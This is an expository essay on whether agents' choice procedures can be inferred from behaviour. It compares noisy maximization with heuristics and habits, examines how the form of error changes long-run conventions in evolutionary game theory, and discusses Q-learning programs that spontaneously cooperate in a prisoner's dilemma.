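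This does not depend on softmax. Haile and colleagues cite a result by the economist Steven Berry that, given any distribution of errors and any choice probabilities, some set of utilities will produce those probabilities. Their own theorem, which covers single agents as well as games, holds the utilities fixed and adjusts the errors. For example, suppose illegal parking is worse than legal parking by 1.386. The error on legal parking is a number drawn uniformly from between −1.25 and 1.25. The error on illegal parking is that number plus 2, minus 2.5 if the sum is above 1.25. Both errors have the same distribution and average zero, and the driver parks illegally exactly 20% of the time. If we draw from between −10 and 10 instead, and subtract 20 when the sum is above 10, the driver chooses the worse option on 90% of trips.

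Even a model in which people reason in steps can be a kind of noise model. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, by Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, describes a model in which players differ in how noisy their choices are and underestimate how sharply others respond to payoffs. The cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player thinks a limited number of steps ahead and assumes that everyone else thinks fewer, is a special case of this model.

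So we can't infer anything about an agent's procedure from its choice frequencies in a single situation. In a simulation, anyone can read the procedure in the agent's code, so this limitation matters only when a modeller claims that real people or AI systems decide as the simulated agents do.

But the sceptic has explained the frequencies only after seeing them. To predict what the agent will do when something changes, the sceptic has to say which utilities and errors will stay the same. Once the sceptic has done so, different procedures give different predictions.

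### Four drivers and a fine

Four groups of drivers each break the rules by parking in a loading bay on 20% of trips. They use a paid bay on the other 80%. The paid bay is better by 1.386.

The first group chooses by softmax at temperature 1, and the second by epsilon-greedy with ε at 0.4. Drivers in the third group pick each bay with a probability equal to the strength of their habit of using it. Drivers in the fourth group are satisficers, who find both bays acceptable and take the first one they reach, which is the loading bay for 20% of them.

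Now the council raises the fine, which lowers the loading bay's average value by 1, to below the satisficers' standard. The table shows how often each group then parks illegally, and what happens if the council changes something else instead.

| Change | Softmax | Epsilon-greedy | Habit | Satisficers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Fine goes up by 1 | 8.4% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
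| Loading bay becomes better than the paid bay by 1 | 73% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Both bays become worse by 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| New one-way system brings 80% of drivers to the loading bay first | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Barriers force everyone into the paid bay for 20 trips, then come down | 20% | 20% | 2.4% | 20% |

The softmax drivers' probability of choosing the loading bay depends on the gap in utility between the two bays. With the higher fine, the paid bay is ahead by 2.386, so the probability is $1/(1+e^{2.386})$, or 0.084. When the loading bay is ahead by 1, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. The epsilon-greedy drivers don't respond to the higher fine because the paid bay was already the best option, but they switch as soon as the best option changes. The satisficers accept any bay that is good enough, so lowering the utility of both bays equally can drive them out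 of the loading bay if the paid bay still meets their standard. When the loading bay improves, most of them still reach an acceptable paid bay first and stop there. The habit changes only with practice. With $k$ at 0.1, each forced trip removes a tenth of the loading bay's remaining strength, and after 20 trips its strength is 2.4%.

A researcher could not tell which drivers compare their options just by raising the fine. The epsilon-greedy drivers are noisy maximizers, but they don't react to a higher fine, and neither do the habitual drivers.

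The sceptic can still describe the habitual drivers by softmax, but must add that their dislike of the loading bay, apart from the fine, shrank by exactly 1 on the day the fine went up. A less contrived reply is that their errors are very large. Suppose a driver overrates the loading bay by 8 on a fifth of trips and underrates it by 2 on the rest, so that the errors average zero. The driver then parks illegally 20% of the time before the fine goes up, after it goes up, and when the loading bay becomes better by 1. Only a bigger change in payoffs, or the forced practice, would distinguish this driver from a habitual one. Requiring the errors on the two bays to be independent and identically distributed rules out this reply, because the better bay must then attract at least half the drivers.

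Economists have turned such requirements into general tests. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) requires that people choose an option more often when its payoff rises, and choose better options more often than worse ones. The habit fails both requirements. Haile and colleagues assume only that the distribution of errors stays the same when payoffs change. Raising or lowering every payoff by the same amount must then leave the choice frequencies unchanged, and the satisficers fail that test. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) develops a related test for games that doesn't assume a particular error distribution.

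Removing options is a less informative test. If an agent maximizes with random utilities, removing one option never makes another less likely to be chosen. The same is true of satisficers who keep searching in the same order, because for any given order, a satisficer chooses like a maximizer who ranks the acceptable options by how early they appear.

### If thinking has a cost

Another way to treat heuristics as maximization is to include the cost of thinking in what the agent maximizes. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, gave the example of someone who must bet on a remote digit of π. Under standard theory, the bettor should compute the digit even if that costs more than the prize. Savage suspected that any attempt to include this cost in the theory would lead to paradox.

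Supporters of resource rationality are more hopeful. *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise* (Oprea and Woodford, 2026) reviews models in which the brain represents quantities imprecisely and compensates for the imprecision. Someone who knows that their estimate of a number is unreliable should adjust it towards the values they usually encounter. This adjustment produces a systematic bias that may be the best possible response to noise.

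In the driving example, habitual drivers lose 1.386 on a fifth of their trips, or 0.277 per trip on average. If comparing the two bays properly takes time and attention worth 0.4 per trip, the habit is the better procedure. Raising the fine by 1 increases the average loss to 0.477, which makes comparing worthwhile. An agent that always used the best procedure for its circumstances would park illegally on 20% of trips until the fine had gone up by 0.614, and then suddenly stop. A softmax driver would park illegally slightly less often with each increase. Both maximize something, in a sense, but the council would see quite different effects from a small increase in fines.

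The sudden stop also requires the habit to be reconsidered when the fine changes. Evolution, training or a moment's reflection may have produced a good procedure for past conditions, but the driver will keep following it until one of these processes revises it. A heuristic's optimality explains why an agent has it, but we still need to know the heuristic to predict the agent's next choice.

### Habits in the laboratory

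Psychologists ran experiments of this kind long before economists wrote down the tests. *Investigating habits* describes an early one by Christopher Adams, in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward. Adams then paired the reward with a drug that causes nausea, let the animals find out that they no longer liked the reward, and returned them to the lever without any reward. An animal that presses because it wants the reward should now press less, and moderately trained animals did. Extensively trained animals keep pressing in such experiments, according to the editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*.

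Persistence alone doesn't show that the animal has stopped comparing values. In the rival account that the editorial describes, the animal learns a long-run value for each action from past rewards and chooses by those stored values. The stored value of pressing is out of date because the animal hasn't pressed the lever since the reward turned bad. An animal that is confused about which action leads to which outcome might also still be choosing by value.

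Separating the two accounts requires varying repetition independently of reward. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) did this with people in a preregistered study, *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*. The more often participants had made a response in training, the stronger the habit was at test, and this kind of habit was largely unrelated to measures of habit that rely on value. This supports the value-free account, at least for simple responses in a laboratory.

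Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed experiments in which a cue prompts people to make a learned response. Making the outcome slightly less attractive, for instance by letting people eat their fill of it, left the response unchanged, but making it thoroughly unattractive disrupted the response. The habitual drivers in the table are therefore an idealization, because a large enough fine would presumably change their behavior.

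### Heuristics with noise of their own

Modeling maximizers as random and heuristics as rigid, as in the examples so far, is largely a convention. According to *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* (Spiliopoulos and Hertwig, 2024), researchers usually leave error out of heuristics because an error term needs a parameter, and heuristics are supposed to have none. But people who face the same gamble twice often choose differently, and no mental process is free of error.

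Spiliopoulos and Hertwig distinguish errors in the final comparison from errors in earlier steps. The maximin heuristic, for instance, considers only the worst outcome of each gamble and picks the gamble whose worst outcome is better. Suppose the worst outcomes are 2 and 5. Someone might read both correctly but still choose the gamble with the 2. Softmax at temperature 1 would put the chance of that error at 4.7%. The person might instead make an error in an earlier step, such as overlooking an outcome.

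Maximin with noise still differs from expected utility maximization. If the best prize in the first gamble rises from 20 to 2,000, a maximin agent's chance of a slip stays at 4.7%, because maximin depends only on the worst outcomes. A noisy maximizer who likes money would very probably switch to that gamble. A modeller can therefore add noise to any of the six procedures and test robustness to noise separately from robustness to structural change.

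Heuristics modeled without noise are hard to compare fairly with other models, because they predict each choice with certainty, whereas a noisy maximizer gives probabilities. Researchers often convert the probabilities into definite predictions and count how many are correct. Probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 then count as opposite predictions, although they are almost the same. Very different models can also end up predicting the same choices. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig recommend giving the heuristic an error term too and scoring both models on their probabilities.

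### People who do both

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that people switch between procedures from one choice to the next. In their model, a noisy maximizer makes each choice with probability $1-\alpha$ and a heuristic makes it with probability $\alpha$. The maximizer picks the better option more often as the difference in value between the options grows, while the heuristic picks the option it prescribes with probability $P_h$ regardless of that difference.

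In their first experiment, 166 students in Zurich guessed which of two urns a sample of four balls had come from. In one version, the left-hand urn held seven black balls and three white, and the right-hand urn held the reverse. The students knew that the computer used the left-hand urn with probability 0.3. A sample of three black balls and one white raises that probability to 0.7, so the best guess is the left-hand urn. Someone using a simple heuristic would ignore the sample and guess the urn that was more likely beforehand, which is the right-hand urn.

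The students made fewer errors when the expected payoffs of the two guesses differed more, as a noise model predicts. But they made many more errors when the heuristic pointed to the wrong urn than in equally difficult cases where it did not apply. Noise that depends only on the payoff gap can't produce that difference.

The second experiment concerned the certainty effect. Many people prefer €16 for sure to an 80% chance of €25, but prefer a 20% chance of €25 to a 25% chance of €16. An expected utility maximizer can't have both preferences, because the second pair is the first with the chances divided by four. The usual explanation is that people are drawn to certainty, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report an argument by McGranaghan and co-authors that noise could be enough. Dividing the chances by four also shrinks the difference in expected utility between the options, so people who prefer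 the safer option choose the riskier one by mistake more often in the second pair than in the first.

To decide between these explanations, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues first estimated how much risk each of 128 participants in Cologne would accept, using a separate set of gambles. They then looked at choices between options that were almost equally good for the participant. A noisy maximizer should be right about half the time in such cases, whichever option is slightly better. In the mixture model, the rates when a sure option is slightly better and slightly worse are

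$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2} + \alpha P_h \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1-\alpha}{2} + \alpha(1-P_h)$$

which differ by $\alpha(2P_h - 1)$. Participants were right about three quarters of the time when the sure option was slightly better and about a quarter of the time when it was slightly worse, an estimated jump of 55.5 percentage points. When both options were risky, the researchers found no significant jump. If the heuristic always picks the sure option, the result implies that it makes about 56% of these decisions.

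This is good evidence against a noisy maximizer of expected utility, but weaker evidence for a separate heuristic, because a noisy maximizer who valued certainty for its own sake would show the same jump. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also found that wrong choices were faster than right ones when the heuristic and maximization favored different options. This fits a quick heuristic, but someone who likes certainty might also choose the sure option quickly.

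Large differences in value between the options are more informative. If people use a heuristic for at least 55.5% of decisions whatever the stakes, they should be right less than 45% of the time when the risky option is better, however much better it is. But the paper's regression for these cases reaches 50% when the risky option is worth about €5.30 more, and keeps rising. If the fitted line holds that far out, either the participants preferred certainty or they used the heuristic less when more was at stake. The paper considers the second possibility as an extension of its model.

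## When does a conclusion survive added noise?

Modellers often expect small errors to have small effects, and a short argument seems to support them. Suppose an agent makes $H$ choices in a row with epsilon-greedy error, and the modeller scores the final outcome between 0 and 1. Until its first error, the noisy agent does exactly what the maximizer would do. It gets through all $H$ choices without an error with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$, and in every other case the score changes by at most 1. Errors therefore move the expected score by at most

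$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$$

At ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.05 for one choice, 0.40 for ten and 0.994 for a hundred. The last bound is almost uninformative, because a score between 0 and 1 can't move by more than 1. Keeping the bound below 0.1 over a hundred choices requires an ε of about 0.001. Adding agents has the same effect as adding choices, so at ε = 0.05 the bound is also 0.994 for a hundred agents who choose once each.

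The argument also assumes that the agents make the same choices as before whenever they don't err. This assumption would fail in Capra's pricing experiment, because the rivals' mistakes changed the best price for everyone. It can also fail for a learning algorithm that explores at random, since the algorithm learns from its own errors.

### What makes small errors matter

Suppose a walker has to take a hundred steps along a narrow ledge, where any misstep is fatal, and misplaces each step with probability 0.05. A maximizer always gets across, but the noisy walker gets across only 0.6% of the time, so the errors do all the damage that the bound allows. On a wide path, where a misstep wastes only that step, the noisy walker wastes 5% of the steps on average, however long the path is. The outcomes differ, despite the same error rate, because the walker can't recover from an error on the ledge.

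Whether a conclusion survives added noise also depends on how many people must err at once to change the outcome. Suppose a hundred people work in a building, and each independently presses the fire alarm by mistake on 5% of days. If one press empties the building, it empties on 99.4% of days. If it takes ten presses on the same day, it empties on 2.8% of days, or about once every 35 days. If an evacuation closed the building for good, the higher threshold would only postpone the closure by a few weeks.

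### How rare mistakes settle a convention

Ten colleagues each use one of two incompatible messaging apps, A and B. Two people who both use A get 2 each, two who both use B get 1 each, and two on different apps get nothing. Every morning, each colleague picks the app that would have done better against yesterday's choices. If a share $x$ of them used A yesterday, A is worth $2x$ and B is worth $1-x$, so A is better when more than a third used it. Without errors, once everyone uses the same app, the group stays with it forever, and the model doesn't determine which app that will be.

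Now suppose each colleague picks the wrong app with probability 0.05. The group leaves B only when at least four people err on the same day, which happens about once in 970 days. It leaves A only when at least seven do, which happens about once in 12 million days. Over a very long period, B is therefore the convention on about 80 days in a million.

In a population of $N$ people, leaving B takes mistakes by about a third of them and leaving A takes mistakes by about two thirds. If everyone errs at rate ε, the two events have probabilities of the order of

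$$\varepsilon^{N/3} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \varepsilon^{2N/3}$$

Both shrink as ε falls, but the second shrinks much faster, so the share of time spent in A approaches one. Game theorists call a state stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not fall to zero as the error rate goes to zero. Here only A is stochastically stable, and they say that uniform mistakes select it.

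Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, proved a general version for symmetric games with two options and two conventions. Large populations settle on the risk-dominant convention, the one whose option pays more when the others are evenly split. Peyton Young reached similar results the same year with players who see only a sample of past play. The risk-dominant convention is not always the one that pays best. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, use a game in which two players get 8 each if both choose option 1 and 6 each if both choose option 2. If they choose differently, the one who chose option 1 gets nothing and the other gets 4. Option 1 is better only if more than 60% of the population chooses it, so uniform mistakes lead the population to option 2, which pays 6 instead of 8.

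This seemed to solve an old problem, since a little noise turned a model with several possible outcomes into a model with one. But the population may take a very long time to reach that outcome. With a hundred colleagues instead of ten, leaving B would take 34 mistakes on the same day, and the group would wait about $8 \times 10^{18}$ days for that to happen, more than a million times the age of the universe. Someone who simulated ten thousand days would see the group keep its first app and correctly report that errors made no difference over that period. Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, recounts that Glenn Ellison raised this objection early on and later showed that a population changes faster when it can move through intermediate conventions.

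### Bergin and Lipman's theorem

The example assumes that the colleagues err equally often whichever app is the convention. Suppose instead that A is better but has a confusing log-in, so that people open the wrong app at rate ε when A is the convention and at rate ε³ when B is. Leaving B still takes mistakes by a third of the population, but the probability of this is now of the order of $(\varepsilon^3)^{N/3} = \varepsilon^N$. The probability of leaving A is larger, of the order of $\varepsilon^{2N/3}$, so the population settles on B. For the ten colleagues at ε = 0.05, A is now the convention on less than one day in a million.

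Bergin and Lipman proved that this can happen in almost any model of this kind. They start with a process that has finitely many states and no mistakes. Its transition matrix $P$ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A long-run prediction is an invariant distribution $q$, which assigns each state a probability that stays the same after every step, so $q = qP$. For the colleagues, $q$ can put any weight on "everyone uses A" and the rest on "everyone uses B".

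They then give every state $i$ its own mistake rate $\varepsilon_i$ and write $M(\varepsilon)$ for the transition matrix with mistakes. The theorem requires three things of $M$:

- It varies continuously with the rates and equals $P$ when they are all zero.
- When all the rates are positive, the population can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The chances of moving out of state $i$ depend on $\varepsilon_i$ and on no other rate.

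Under these conditions, a modeller who can freely choose positive mistake rates that shrink to zero can make the long-run behaviour of the noisy process approach any invariant distribution $q$ of the process without mistakes. For example, it can approach A all the time, B all the time, or A 70% of the time and B the rest.

If every error rate is a fixed multiple of one common rate, and the transition probabilities are polynomials in the rates, then the multiples don't affect which states are stochastically stable. To change the stable states, the rates must be free to shrink at different speeds. The multiples can still affect which convention is more common when error rates are above zero. Suppose the ten colleagues err a hundredth as often under B as under A. A is the stochastically stable convention, but at an error rate of 5% under A, the group follows B more than 99.9% of the time. A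 becomes the more common convention only when the error rate under A falls below about 0.26%, and at that rate the group would leave B about once in $10^{16}$ days.

Bergin and Lipman argue that nobody can rule out unequal error rates without a theory of why people err, though they don't claim to know the right rates. They give several reasons to expect unequal rates, including that people who experiment on purpose should do so less when they are already doing well, and that people who miscalculate should do so more often in complicated situations. In their game, if people experiment at rate $\varepsilon^a$ when everyone earns 8 and at rate $\varepsilon$ when everyone earns 6, any $a$ above 1.5 is enough to select the better-paying convention in a large population.

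As the mistake rates go to zero, however, the long-run behaviour always approaches an invariant distribution of the process without mistakes. The prediction that nearly all the colleagues will end up on the same app therefore holds for every form of vanishing noise that the theorem covers, but whether that app is A depends on the form of noise.

### Errors that depend on what they cost

One reply is to rule out noise that depends on the name of an option. Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, lets the odds between two options depend on the payoff difference $d$ between them:

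$$\log \frac{P(1)}{P(2)} = \beta\, g(d)$$

A larger β means less noise, and $g$ never decreases. The noise is symmetric if $g(-d) = -g(d)$, which means that an error that loses a given amount of payoff is equally likely whichever option is better. Uniform mistakes and softmax are both symmetric. Blume proved that with symmetric noise, large populations settle on the risk-dominant convention in every symmetric two-by-two coordination game. For any noise of this form that is not symmetric, they settle on the other convention in some game. The noise in the log-in example is not symmetric, because people err more often under A than under B even when both errors lose the same payoff.

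As with a single agent, unbiased errors are not enough to preserve the result in a population. In a game that Blume constructs, errors that average zero still lead the population to the wrong convention. Under mild conditions, the result holds if the errors are independent and have the same distribution for both options.

Blume shows that the result still holds if each agent has a different symmetric noise process. *Conventions revisited* generalizes this by defining a condition on a single agent's choice rule, which requires an asymmetry between the options. Any mixture of agents whose rules satisfy this condition keeps the same convention stable.

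van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, go further and derive the error rates. Their players have a trembling hand and can steady it with effort. A player who keeps the chance of a slip at ε pays a cost $\delta v(\varepsilon)$, which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. If a slip loses the player $l$ on average, the best ε satisfies

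$$-v'(\varepsilon) = \frac{l}{\delta}$$

With their example cost function, $v(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon - \log \varepsilon$, this becomes $\varepsilon = \delta/(\delta + l)$. If a colleague who slips is equally likely to open either app, the average loss $l$ from a slip is 1 when everyone uses A and 0.5 when everyone uses B. At δ = 0.05, people slip 4.8% of the time under A and 9.1% under B. As δ falls, both rates shrink roughly in proportion to it, and their ratio approaches two. People take less care under B, which gives the group a second reason to leave it.

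The risk-dominant convention survives in every symmetric two-by-two coordination game, because a mistake there always loses more than a mistake in the other convention. In asymmetric games it can fail. In one of van Damme and Weibull's examples, the players get 5 and 1 in the risk-dominant convention and 2 each in the other. The player who gets 1 has little reason to be careful, which can upset the convention if errors that lose 1 are vastly more common than errors that lose 2. Van Damme and Weibull rule this out by assuming that, for any two sizes of loss, the ratio between the error rates stays bounded as noise vanishes. Softmax, the most common noise model, violates this assumption, so their proof for asymmetric games doesn't cover it. At temperature 0.2, a softmax agent makes an error that loses 1 about 0.7% of the time and one that loses 2 about 0.005% of the time, and the ratio grows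 without limit as the temperature falls.

Kolstad, responding to an earlier version of the paper, argues that the result comes from assuming that players consider what a mistake would lose them when they choose how careful to be, not from the effort cost. The two sides do differ on this assumption. In Bergin and Lipman's game, a player who strays from the convention that pays 8 gets 4, a loss of 4, while one who strays from the convention that pays 6 gets nothing, a loss of 6. People who guard against losses are more careful in the convention that pays 6, whereas people who are less careful and experiment more when they earn little would stray from it more. Both patterns seem plausible, and they favour opposite conventions.

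### Where symmetric noise models disagree

Symmetry settles the matter only while payoffs change in proportion to the number of people choosing an option. Sandholm (2006), in *Simple Formulas for Stationary Distributions and Stochastically Stable States*, takes up an example of Blume's in which they don't. We can read it as a decision about joining a network. Staying out is worth 1, and joining is worth $3.5x^2$ when a share $x$ of the population has joined, so joining is better once 53% have done so. With uniform mistakes, building the network takes more errors than dismantling it, and a large population stays out. Softmax also takes account of what each error costs. Joining an empty network costs 1, and leaving a full one costs 2.5. Averaged over all values of $x$, the advantage of joining is

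$$\int_0^1 (3.5x^2 - 1)\,dx \approx 0.17$$

which is positive, so under softmax nearly everyone ends up joining. The two formulas that modellers use most often thus give opposite predictions for the same game, with no asymmetry in either.

The amount of noise can matter as well as its form. Sandholm describes a game played by a large population whose members choose by softmax. Nearly everyone chooses the same option at temperatures below about 0.06, and about half choose it at higher temperatures. But if the only candidate predictions are that everyone chooses A or that everyone chooses B, changing the amount of softmax or uniform noise can't switch the prediction from one to the other.

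With more than two options, the results vary more with the kind of error assumed. In *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, Hwang, Lim and colleagues study two groups whose members meet in pairs to divide something and get paid only if both name the same division. They compare uniform errors with softmax errors, and errors in any direction with errors in which people only demand more than their best response, perhaps to see whether they can get away with it. Each of the four combinations leads to a different bargaining norm as the errors vanish.

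To see how far apart the norms can be, let the pairs divide €100. The first party's payoff is the number of euros it gets, and the second party's is five times the square root of that number. The formulas that Hwang and colleagues give then lead to these divisions:

| Errors | First party | Second party |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, in any direction | €62 | €38 |
| Uniform, only asking for more | €67 | €33 |
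| Softmax, in any direction | €56 | €44 |
| Softmax, only asking for more | €39 | €61 |

In all four rows the agents almost always choose the best response. Measuring the second party's payoff in different units would change the softmax rows but not the uniform rows, because softmax errors depend on the size of the payoffs.

Changing how agents value uncertain payoffs can reverse the selection even if the errors stay the same. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replace the average payoff with

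$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log E\!\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where $R$ is the random payoff and a positive β (which here has nothing to do with noise) means a taste for risk. In Bergin and Lipman's game, uniform mistakes select the convention that pays 8 once β exceeds about 0.14. An agent with that β values an even chance of 8 or nothing at about 5.1, instead of the average of 4.

Mohammadi and colleagues also identify conventions that survive under any risk attitude, whether errors are uniform or softmax. Such a convention pays at least as much as the other, the worst payoff from choosing its option is at least as high, and it is strictly better in one of these respects. App A qualifies, since it pays more than B when people match and the same when they don't. But the confusing log-in still made the colleagues choosing between the apps settle on B.

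### How people err in experiments

Several of these disputes depend on how real people make mistakes. In *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, Mäs and Nax (2016) report an experiment in which people played coordination games on a network, and 96% of their decisions were best responses to the current situation. People deviated from the best response less often when doing so would have lowered their payoff more. This is evidence against uniform errors and supports the assumption behind van Damme and Weibull's reply.

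Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, studied a large group whose two halves preferred different conventions. How often people deviated from the best response depended on what the best response would have earned them, but not on what the deviation would earn. This conflicts with softmax, in which both payoffs count. If the finding is right, people respond more to how well they could be doing than to what they would lose by a mistake, which is closer to Bergin and Lipman's worry than to the reply. Deviations also became rarer during the session, whereas the standard models hold the error rate constant. Bergin and Lipman cite a further result of Blume's that if mistakes in a state quickly become rarer with each visit, more than one long-run outcome is again possible.

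In an experiment on their division game, Hwang and colleagues hid each side's payoffs from the other so that ideas of fairness could not guide the choices. Errors depended on payoffs, and 83% of them could be read as attempts to get more. On this evidence they consider the equal-payoff norm, the last row of the table, the most likely of the four. Laboratory sessions are too short to show whether a population would reach that norm. The limit theorems also depend on how fast different errors would vanish as people became more careful, and an error rate of a few per cent cannot show that.

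A modeller can avoid the limit by claiming robustness only to a stated form of noise, at stated rates and over a stated time. For the ten colleagues, the full claim would be that A is the more common convention in the long run if they err independently, 5% of the time under A and more than about 0.45% of the time under B.

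## Can changing the procedure reverse a conclusion that noise leaves standing?

We can test the claim on a real model by taking a conclusion that holds under the usual kinds of random error and checking whether it still holds when agents decide in some other way. A small game about pooling money works well because we can derive a noisy maximizer's behaviour in one line.

### A game in which keeping the money always pays

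Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, study two players, Alice and Bob, who each hold $2. Each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep the money or put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor $g$, somewhere between 1 and 2, and the players then split it equally, whether or not they paid in. Alice's payoffs are:

| | Bob contributes | Bob keeps |
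|---|---|---|
| Alice contributes | $2g$ | $g$ |
| Alice keeps | $2+g$ | $2$ |

Whatever Bob does, Alice earns $2-g$ more by keeping. But if both contribute, they each get $2g$, more than the 2 they each get if both keep. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

A maximizer keeps the money. A softmax maximizer contributes with probability

$$P(\text{contribute}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(2-g)/T}}$$

which is below one half at every temperature, because $2-g$ is positive. At $g = 1.8$, where keeping gains only 0.2, Alice contributes 12% of the time at temperature 0.1 and 45% at temperature 1. Bob's mistakes make no difference, since the gap is the same whatever Bob does. An epsilon-greedy Alice contributes with probability ε/2, or 5% of the time at ε = 0.1. Any other errors that are independent and identically distributed also leave keeping at least as common as contributing. So the conclusion that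 players mostly keep their money is about as robust to noise as a conclusion can be.

### Programs that learn to contribute

Banchio and Mantegazza let two Q-learning programs play this game over and over. The programs don't know the rules and don't remember earlier rounds. Each stores only two numbers, an estimate of what contributing is worth and an estimate of what keeping is worth. In every round it chooses by the epsilon-greedy rule, with these estimates in place of utilities. It then updates the estimate for the action $a$ that it took, using the payoff $r$ that it received:

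$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(b) - Q(a)\right]$$

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. The discount factor γ sets how much the next round counts relative to this one. Banchio and Mantegazza used α = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, and ran the programs for 100,000 rounds.

The programs learned to keep their money only when $g$ was low. When $g$ was higher, they contributed in most rounds, with short, irregular spells of keeping. Banchio and Mantegazza also derived a formula for how often programs that fall into this pattern prefer contributing. At ε = 0.1, it gives 86% of the time for $g = 1.2$, 97% for $g = 1.5$ and 99% for $g = 1.8$. With the random picks included, the programs contribute in about 83%, 92% and 94% of rounds, compared with 5% for a maximizer that errs at the same rate.

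The pattern needs experiments to be rare enough. It can persist only if

$$\varepsilon < 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

which is 18% for $g = 1.2$ and 67% for $g = 1.8$. Above that level, Banchio and Mantegazza show, programs that start with the same estimates as each other always end up preferring to keep. Below it, the outcome depends on the estimates they start with.

### Why they contribute

The programs don't store each other's past actions, so they can't reward or punish each other for them. The explanation is how quickly the two estimates change.

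Suppose $g = 1.8$ and both programs have been contributing for a long time. A program that contributes earns 3.6 when the other contributes and 1.8 in the 5% of rounds when the other keeps by accident, for an average of 3.51. With a discount factor of 0.9, earning 3.51 every round is worth 35.1, and both programs' estimates of the value of contributing are near that figure. Occasionally a program keeps by accident and earns 3.8, which raises its estimate of the value of keeping. Suppose Alice's estimate for keeping has just risen above 35.1, while Bob's is slightly below it.

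| | Alice: contribute | Alice: keep | Bob: contribute | Bob: keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 35.10 | 35.11 | 35.10 | 35.05 |
| After round 1, in which only Bob contributes | 35.10 | 35.12 | 35.01 | 35.05 |
| After round 2, in which both keep | 35.10 | 35.05 | 35.01 | 34.97 |

In round 1 Alice keeps and does well. Bob contributes and gets only 1.8, which lowers Bob's estimate of contributing enough to make keeping look better. In round 2 both keep and get 2 each, and both then lower their estimates of keeping. Their estimates of contributing don't change, because neither contributed. Contributing now looks better to both again, and in round 3 they go back to it.

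Alice's estimate for keeping can recover only through accidents, which happen in one round in twenty and each raise it by less than 0.02. Making up for one round of joint keeping takes about five accidents, or about a hundred rounds, which is why the programs' estimates are higher for contributing about 99% of the time. Alice and Bob switch at almost the same moment, so her estimate for contributing rarely reflects what it is worth when Bob keeps. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.

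### Is this really a different procedure?

Like a noisy maximizer, the programs compare two scores and usually take the higher one, with epsilon-greedy errors. But a maximizer scores an action by the utility the game gives it, while these programs score it by a running estimate that changes only when they take the action.

Banchio and Mantegazza prove that this detail is responsible. They consider a program that updates both estimates after every round, using what the other action would have earned against the same move by the opponent. This program always learns to keep its money, even though its error rate and way of choosing are unchanged.

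The same contrast appears in a pricing game with no random choices. Two firms can each charge 0.5 or 2. They earn 1 each if both charge the high price and 0.625 each if both charge the low one. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 1.25 and leaves the rival with nothing. Programs that update only their estimate for the price they charged can get stuck at the high price, depending on their starting estimates, while programs that update their estimates for both prices end up at the low one.

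A sceptic could still call the Q-learner a maximizer with mistaken beliefs and treat the gap between its estimates and the true values as error. But these errors would depend on both players' past actions, and Alice's would be correlated with Bob's. None of the standard noise models has either feature. A better objection is that the maximizer knows the rules of the game and the program doesn't, so the comparison changes the agents' knowledge as well as their procedure. Knowledge alone doesn't explain the result, though. All four payoffs in the table are different, so a program that knew the rules could work out from its own payoff what the other player did, and then what payoff its other action would have given. But the update rule above has no step that does this.

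### How long the cooperation lasts

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that cooperation of this kind eventually breaks down. Their result covers memoryless learners of the same type in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and price competition. With the learning rate fixed, the share of time in which both players keep approaches one as the rate of epsilon-greedy experiments shrinks towards zero, so joint keeping is the only stochastically stable outcome.

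Suppose both programs keep and their estimates have settled. If Alice alone tries contributing, the payoff is $g$, as Alice's estimate already implies, so nothing changes. Contributing looks better than before only if both try it in the same round, which has a probability of order ε². A series of single experiments, each with a probability of order ε, can lead the programs out of cooperation. As experiments become rarer, cooperation therefore becomes much harder to enter than to leave.

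Banchio and Mantegazza derive their formula in a different limit, holding the experiment rate fixed while the learning rate shrinks towards zero. The estimates then move smoothly by their average change, and two programs that start alike remain so. In an actual run, each program's estimates change according to what it happens to earn, so the two programs come to differ by chance. According to Xu and Zhao, once these differences are large enough, the programs fall into joint keeping, which is hard to leave.

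Xu and Zhao re-ran the contribution game to see which account fits better. Under the formula, fewer experiments should mean more cooperation, but when Xu and Zhao cut the experiment rate from 0.1 to 0.00001, cooperation became less common at values of $g$ up to 1.6. A smaller learning rate should bring the simulations closer to the formula. When they cut it from 0.05 to 0.005, with the experiment rate still low, cooperation appeared only when $g$ was about 1.8 or more. At that learning rate, the programs eventually learned to keep even at $g = 1.87$, where keeping gains only 0.13 per round. The formula fits well at the settings that Banchio and Mantegazza chose but poorly at others.

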